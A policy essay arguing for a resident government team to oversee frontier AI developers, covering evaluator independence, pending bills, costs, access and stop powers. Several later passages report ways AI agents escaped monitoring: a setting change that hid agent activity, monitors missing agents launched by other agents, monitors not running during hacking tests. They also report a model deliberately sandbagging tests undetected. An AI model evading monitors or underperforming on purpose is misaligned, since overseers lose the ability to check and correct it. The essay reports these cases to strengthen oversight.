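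Accenture's other business may matter more to it than the evaluation fees. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even a contract worth $200 million a year would be only about 0.3 percent of that. But Accenture makes money by helping companies and governments use AI. If many of its clients use Claude on its advice, a damaging finding about Claude would embarrass Accenture as well as Anthropic. On the other hand, Accenture can hire quickly, Faculty has already tested models for several developers, and few organisations without commercial ties could supply a large team soon.

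Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI, which Goodfire will assess, considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might one day sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their executives, though it did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, which it needed to analyse the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation. In the six months to August it raised commitments of about $71 million, nearly five times the American centre's annual budget, though it may spend the money over several years. Anthropic has discussed having METR do some embedded evaluation with this funding. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's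 independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing payment from AI companies is unlikely to satisfy critics who object to such ties.

METR is funded independently, but it still depends on developers' goodwill. In a footnote to its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. The investigators wrote that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Any evaluator without a legal right of entry probably feels the same pressure, because the developer decides whether to invite it back.

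Some evaluators hope to reduce this dependence by making outside review routine. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can learn, but argues that an organisation working with several developers could build expertise in detecting deceptive models that each company would struggle to develop alone. This works only if outside review becomes normal practice across the industry, which would also make an evaluator less dependent on any one company's goodwill.

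A law could go further by making outside review compulsory. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with its rules. Developers could no longer avoid an audit, but they would still be the auditor's client because they would hire it.

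## Designing a government team for an AI developer

An auditor that the government picks and pays does not have to please the developer to win its next contract. The government could employ the auditors itself, send private auditors, or let the industry run its own inspectorate under official supervision. Each arrangement has serious advocates and could fail in a different way.

### Who should do the work

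In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes a public supervisor that, like bank supervisors, would have both wide access to information and discretion over how to act on it. A law would forbid developers from using more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model unless they accepted supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question staff. At first they would mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

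Discretion suits a field where nobody yet knows which rules will matter. A team assigned to a whole company can also follow decisions that a test of one model would miss, such as how the company uses its models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, likewise argue that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

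An official who can demand any document and delay any product could also use those powers to punish a company that has annoyed the president. The White House has already removed a director of the American testing centre because he once worked for Anthropic. Making the supervisor an independent agency would give companies less protection than it used to. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the president has been able to dismiss the leaders of such agencies at will since the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

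A supervisor also gives thieves another place to steal developers' secrets from. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. An agency that kept copies of six developers' training methods would be a more attractive target for a foreign intelligence service than any one of the developers.

Stein and colleagues compared nine American and European auditing regimes and found that governments did more of the checking themselves where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive, and claims were expensive to verify. They therefore want public bodies to run the tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors, under public oversight, could test models from the outside and check companies' security and management.

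The study's scores for how much public involvement oversight needs depend heavily on judgement. On a scale from 1 to 3, cybersecurity at nuclear plants averages 2.66 and company accounts average 1.43. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, so it might need nearly as little public involvement as accounting or more than nuclear cybersecurity. The study also describes how governments divide the work but doesn't measure which division works best.

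However, I would not leave the job of reviewing management to private auditors. Much of the failure at Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank was in how managers handled warnings. OpenAI excluded questions about its own safeguards and repairs from the Hugging Face investigation. Private auditors may need legal backing most when they ask these kinds of questions.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, proposes that private evaluators do nearly all of the oversight on the government's behalf. A few of them would work permanently at each developer, reading its Slack messages and logs, and would have a direct line to officials. Leicht thinks the government lacks the talent for this and that evaluators already know how the companies' safety teams talk and work. He expects that employees would stop posting in a Slack channel if officials joined it. He also worries that a team built inside one department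 might go unused if another wins the competition to run AI policy. He considers permanent government staff inside private companies too intrusive and compares the idea to Chinese practice.

These are good reasons to use private evaluators, but little would separate them from the government. In the version Leicht thinks could start soonest, the White House phones a developer and asks it to let the evaluators in. No law would limit what officials could ask the evaluators to look for. Leicht calls this way of governing objectionable and would prefer legislation, but he doubts that Congress will act in time. His proposal also depends on particular people, and one of the officials he imagines making the calls, Sean Cairncross, has since left.

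The remaining option is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces an industry's rules while a government agency supervises it. The American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Thomas reports that in July the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop for an AI version.

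Thomas would make membership compulsory for any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board, and the president could not dismiss them. A charge on companies that provide computing power would fund the organisation, which could pay engineers about $1 million a year. Thomas uses that figure as the benchmark for good engineers, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much.

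Political insulation and pay are advantages of an industry body, but members could gain control of one for AI much more easily than they could of FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm matters much. If an AI body had six members, every rule would affect a large share of them, and their staff would know one another. Developers might check each other's excesses, as Thomas hopes, since each would like its rivals to face scrutiny, but they would also all want rules that are cheap to follow.

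All three alternatives still need a competent public agency. Stein and colleagues want it to run the most sensitive tests, Leicht accepts that someone in government must oversee the evaluators, and Thomas's industry body needs its supervisor's approval to make binding rules. An agency that cannot judge the work itself would be in the same position as the Pentagon officials who handed satellite engineering to contractors.

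The government should first build its own team with legal powers, then bring in private evaluators whom it selects and assigns. Under a similar proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the government would do the main assurance work, accredit private verifiers, and assign some of them to developers itself. An industry body could still help write technical standards.

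### The bills in Congress

The most important federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, takes a different approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. The government would license these organisations and could revoke a licence.

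Under the bill, developers would report some events that have harmed nobody. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, lists theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. It adds that the GAO would report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the industry.

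The main power to stop a model is for emergencies. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* summarises this as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, says the developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Fines could reach $10 million per violation per day.

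The government could not use any other federal power to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. This limit should make arbitrary orders harder to issue, though an administration might get around it by citing a different ground, such as the general national security concerns behind June's export controls.

The bill would leave the government with the same difficulty that meat inspectors have with a persistently dirty plant, because a problem can be serious long before catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early. States might also lose some powers. Saxena reports that Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

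Three smaller bills cover parts of the problem:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit their most powerful models for testing at the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Fines would start at $1 million a day. PolicyRisk listed no votes on it by May 2026, eight months after its introduction.
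- The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require certain developers to be able to shut down their systems, as Benedetto and Lewis (2026), in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, explain.
- A Senate bill from the same month, listed in AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), would settle how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models.

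None of the four is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred that bill to two committees the day it was introduced. In September, Obernolte hoped that a combined bill would get a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Any bill this Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what they will do about AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for safety rules on frontier models. But its *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that a Democratic Congress and a Republican president make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

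### GovAI's seven questions

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has published the most complete plan for putting outsiders inside a developer. Charnock and colleagues organise it around seven questions, which they answer for private evaluators working by agreement with the developer. The table shows how I would change their answers for a government team.

| Question | GovAI's answer for private evaluators | Answer for a government team |
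|---|---|---|
| What should they examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on those agents, and whether models behave as intended | The same, plus how managers respond to warnings |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, with a stated reason for any refusal | By legal right; the developer can appeal but not refuse |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Continuously |
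| When do they look? | All the time, with extra investigations after incidents or major changes | The same, with unannounced checks |
| What terms apply? | A contract covering access, security, independence and legal protection | A statute that also limits how officials may use what they learn |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least quarterly, which the developer can redact narrowly | The same, but the agency decides on redactions and a court can review them |
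| Where do unresolved concerns go? | To a senior safety employee, then the board, and eventually the government | To a named official with a deadline, then to outsiders who can check that official |

The answer on duration does not change, because a developer's systems change just as quickly whoever is watching them.

Access is the biggest difference between a government team and a voluntary evaluator. A voluntary evaluator has to limit its requests to what the developer will accept. Charnock and colleagues warn, for example, that developers may not volunteer for unannounced visits. A government team does not need the developer's agreement, so it can check a monitoring system without notice during normal operations. But developers would have a new reason to be guarded, because what they show an official could lead to a penalty.

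Trade secrets would have stronger legal protection with a government team than with private evaluators. A private evaluator who leaks one mainly breaks a contract, whereas a federal employee who discloses one without authorisation can go to prison. But secrecy rules for officials can also hide an agency's failures, as they did for years in banking. The American testing centre stopped publishing its assessments when the White House told it to, so the law should require a government team to publish its assessments.

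GovAI treats the government as the last resort when a company's board fails to act. If the evaluators already work for the government, the last resort has to be someone else, such as an inspector general, a congressional committee or a court. GovAI also wants evaluators to keep their whistleblower rights, and members of a government team need the same protection against their own superiors.

### Where the older industries are a poor guide

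Reactors and banks have accepted measures of danger, such as the legal limit on coolant leaks at Davis-Besse or a bank's capital ratio, even if inspectors sometimes misread them. AI developers have no equivalent, and reassuring figures can mislead. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI said its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of internal traffic. But the relevant monitors were not running on the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

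Until better measures exist, the team could require each developer, before a training run or an internal release, to write down its safety claims and what evidence would prove them wrong. Apollo's work at OpenAI already starts from specific claims. Developers would prefer claims that are easy to meet, so the agency should be able to add its own and apply them to every developer.

A second difference is how quickly AI developers change their systems. The NRC gives inspectors two years to qualify, and by then an AI developer may have replaced most of what they studied. During METR's pilot at Anthropic, the evaluator found that changing one setting could make an agent's activity look as if it came from a different program, so that it was no longer monitored. The evaluator also found that the monitors missed agents launched by other agents, and Anthropic fixed that flaw in less than 24 hours.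 A written finding can therefore be out of date before anyone at headquarters reads it, but a resident team can retest the repair the same week.

Engineers would have to train in shorter stages. An engineer might qualify to test monitoring systems in three months, start that work, and then study training runs. Each qualification could expire after a year unless the engineer passed an updated test. The engineers would at first be specialists who could not cover for one another, but waiting for fully qualified generalists would leave most posts empty.

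The volume of work is also far greater than at a power plant. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million tasks a day, and each member of a 20-person team can read the records of 20 tasks. The team covers 400 tasks, or 0.04 percent. If one task in 1,000 involves misconduct, a random sample of 400 has a 33 percent chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). If the rate is one in 100,000, the chance falls to 0.4 percent. These figures are hypothetical, but doubling the number of readers would clearly not solve the problem.

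The team would have to use an AI tool to search the records, and then check the tool's work. The team could hide 50 records of known misconduct among the real ones and count how many the tool finds. If it finds 40, it probably misses about a fifth of that kind of misconduct, but the test would not measure how well it finds kinds the team didn't think to plant. Using a model from another company would reduce the risk that the tool shares the faults of the model it is checking.

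Charnock and colleagues cite METR research in which monitors caught 80 percent of misconduct when they could read an agent's reasoning, compared with 52 percent when they could not. That advantage may not last. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when prompted to, could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught by monitors designed to notice it.

The small number of companies makes a permanent team at each affordable, but it also makes several older safeguards harder to use. Rotating staff is riskier than it is in banking, where examiners carry few valuable trade secrets from one bank to the next. An engineer who moves from OpenAI's team to Anthropic's may know exactly what Anthropic would most like to learn. With only six companies, removing names from statistics does little to hide which company is which, and comparing the companies is a weak way to find out which practices prevent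 accidents.

### What a team would cost

Suppose, as an illustration, that the agency creates 20 posts for each of six developers, at $300,000 a post including overheads. Twenty is a reasonable size to try because the New York Fed's teams for its largest firms averaged about 22 people in 2014, counting risk specialists.

The 120 posts would cost $36 million a year, 3.6 times the $10 million Congress gave the American testing centre for 2026. They would cost $42 million at IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, and $120 million if every post cost as much as Thomas's $1 million engineer.

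How much oversight this provides depends on how long people stay. The next table uses the turnover formula given earlier, assuming that the agency takes six months to fill a post and a recruit takes a year to qualify.

| | 25% leave each year | 10% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| Departures a year | 30 | 12 |
| Empty posts | 15 | 6 |
| Posts held by learners | 30 | 12 |
| Posts held by qualified staff | 75 | 102 |
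| Qualified staff per developer | 12.5 | 17 |
| Cost of filled posts | $31.5 million | $34.2 million |
| Cost per qualified person | $420,000 | $335,000 |

Lower turnover gives the agency 27 more qualified people for an extra $2.7 million. With 25 percent turnover, the agency would need about 163 posts to have 102 qualified people. About 143 of those posts would be filled at any time, at a cost of $42.8 million. The agency could therefore pay each of the 114 people in the low-turnover case up to about $75,000 more a year and still save money, provided the higher pay is what persuades them to stay.

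Besides salaries, the budget would have to cover AI use and secure offices and computers. METR's analysis of the Hugging Face records used about $400,000 worth of AI. One investigation of that size at each developer every quarter would add $9.6 million a year.

Finding the staff would be harder than finding the money. Split equally, $36 million is $6 million per developer, while Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its partnership with Accenture. But the agency would need to fill 120 technical posts, about as many as Britain's AISI has filled since 2023 and probably several times as many as the American centre has. Hiring quickly could also take most of the staff from the private evaluators that the agency would need as partners.

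The agency should therefore start with two developers and 40 posts, costing $12 million a year, and add more developers as it trains people. Political favouritism could easily influence the choice of the first two, so the law should require the agency to choose them using a published measure, such as how much computing power each developer allocates to its own AI agents.

### Access

The law should give the team the same access as the developer's senior safety researchers. That includes code, training records, saved copies of models from different stages of training, and the message channels where staff discuss safety. Team members should be able to speak privately to any employee, which OpenAI's November terms do not allow Apollo to do. If the developer thinks a request goes beyond the law, it can appeal to the head of the agency and then to a court, but it should have to preserve the requested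 material in the meantime.

To limit leaks, the team should read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and devices, and never take away a copy of a model's weights. It should need a specific reason to look at customers' data or at unreleased products that have no bearing on safety. It should keep interview notes and complaints on the agency's own computers, where the developer's managers cannot see them.

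The same law should confine the team to severe risks and forbid it from sharing what it learns with officials who award contracts, negotiate trade or investigate the company's politics. An inspector general should keep a log of every request and check whether the agency treats similar developers alike. If one company receives three times as many demands as its rivals after its chief executive criticises the president, the inspector general would see this in the log. A determined administration could still ignore or replace the inspector general, so developers also need a right to go to court.

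### Stop powers

The team leader should be able to pause one specific activity, such as a hacking test or a group of agents with internet access, for up to three days. Only the agency's head should be able to extend the pause, to a maximum of 30 days, and should have to give technical reasons in writing. Suspending a whole model or training run for longer would require an order like the one in the FRONTIER Act, with a fast hearing where the government must justify the suspension.

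Officials are more likely to use a power this narrow, because it harms the developer far less than withdrawing a product would. Developers routinely save copies of a model as they train it, so a paused training run can usually resume close to where it stopped. The developer would still lose time on very expensive computers, and the agency could lose much of its support after a few mistaken pauses.

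A cautious team leader may never pause anything, so the developer should need the agency's approval in advance for some decisions. I would include switching off monitoring of agents that can reach a model's weights, and restarting a system after a serious incident. The agency should have to answer within five working days, and the list has to stay short or the team will spend its time on paperwork. If a developer withholds records or repeatedly misses repair deadlines, a daily fine that rises over time would work better than a pause.

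### Reporting line

The team leader should report to one senior official, who reports to the agency's head. A warning is more likely to weaken in a longer chain, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. An urgent finding should reach the agency's head within a day. The head should have to accept or reject it in writing within two weeks, or sooner if the developer plans to release the model before then.

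If the agency's head rejects a finding or misses the deadline, the team leader should be able to send it to the inspector general, who should be able to send it to the relevant congressional committees, in secret if necessary. The White House should receive urgent warnings at the same time as the head but should have no right to edit them. Presidents will still influence the agency, but the written record makes it harder for them to do so unnoticed.

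Where the agency sits in government matters less than these rules, but it should not be responsible for promoting the industry. Thomas suggests separating the testing centre's evaluators from NIST and building a regulator around them inside the Commerce Department. That is probably the fastest way to start, since the skilled people already work at Commerce. But Commerce also exists to help American business, so Congress should give the new body its own budget and power to publish.

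### Rotation

Team members should normally stay with one developer for four years. They need a year to qualify, so a shorter posting would waste much of their training. A longer one would increase the risk from familiarity, which evidence from medical device inspections suggests can start to make inspectors less attentive quite early. The government should stagger moves so that no more than a third of a team changes in a year.

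Staff who move from overseeing one developer to overseeing a rival should first spend six months in the central office, comparing how all the developers handle one problem. By then, much of what they know about the first company's methods will be out of date. About eight of the 20 posts for each developer should go to specialists who work across companies, so that every team has regular visitors who have seen other ways of doing things. Once a year, the agency should assign private evaluators to re-examine part of each team's work and publish what the team missed.

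Former team members should wait a year before joining any frontier developer, because a rival might want their knowledge even more than the company they oversaw would. This rule would exclude most of an AI engineer's best-paid options, whereas a departing bank examiner can still work for thousands of other banks. The agency should therefore pay leavers during that year, which would remove one reason for good engineers to refuse the job. Even at the full $300,000 each, the payments would cost $3.6 million a year if 10 percent of the staff left and all of them went to developers.
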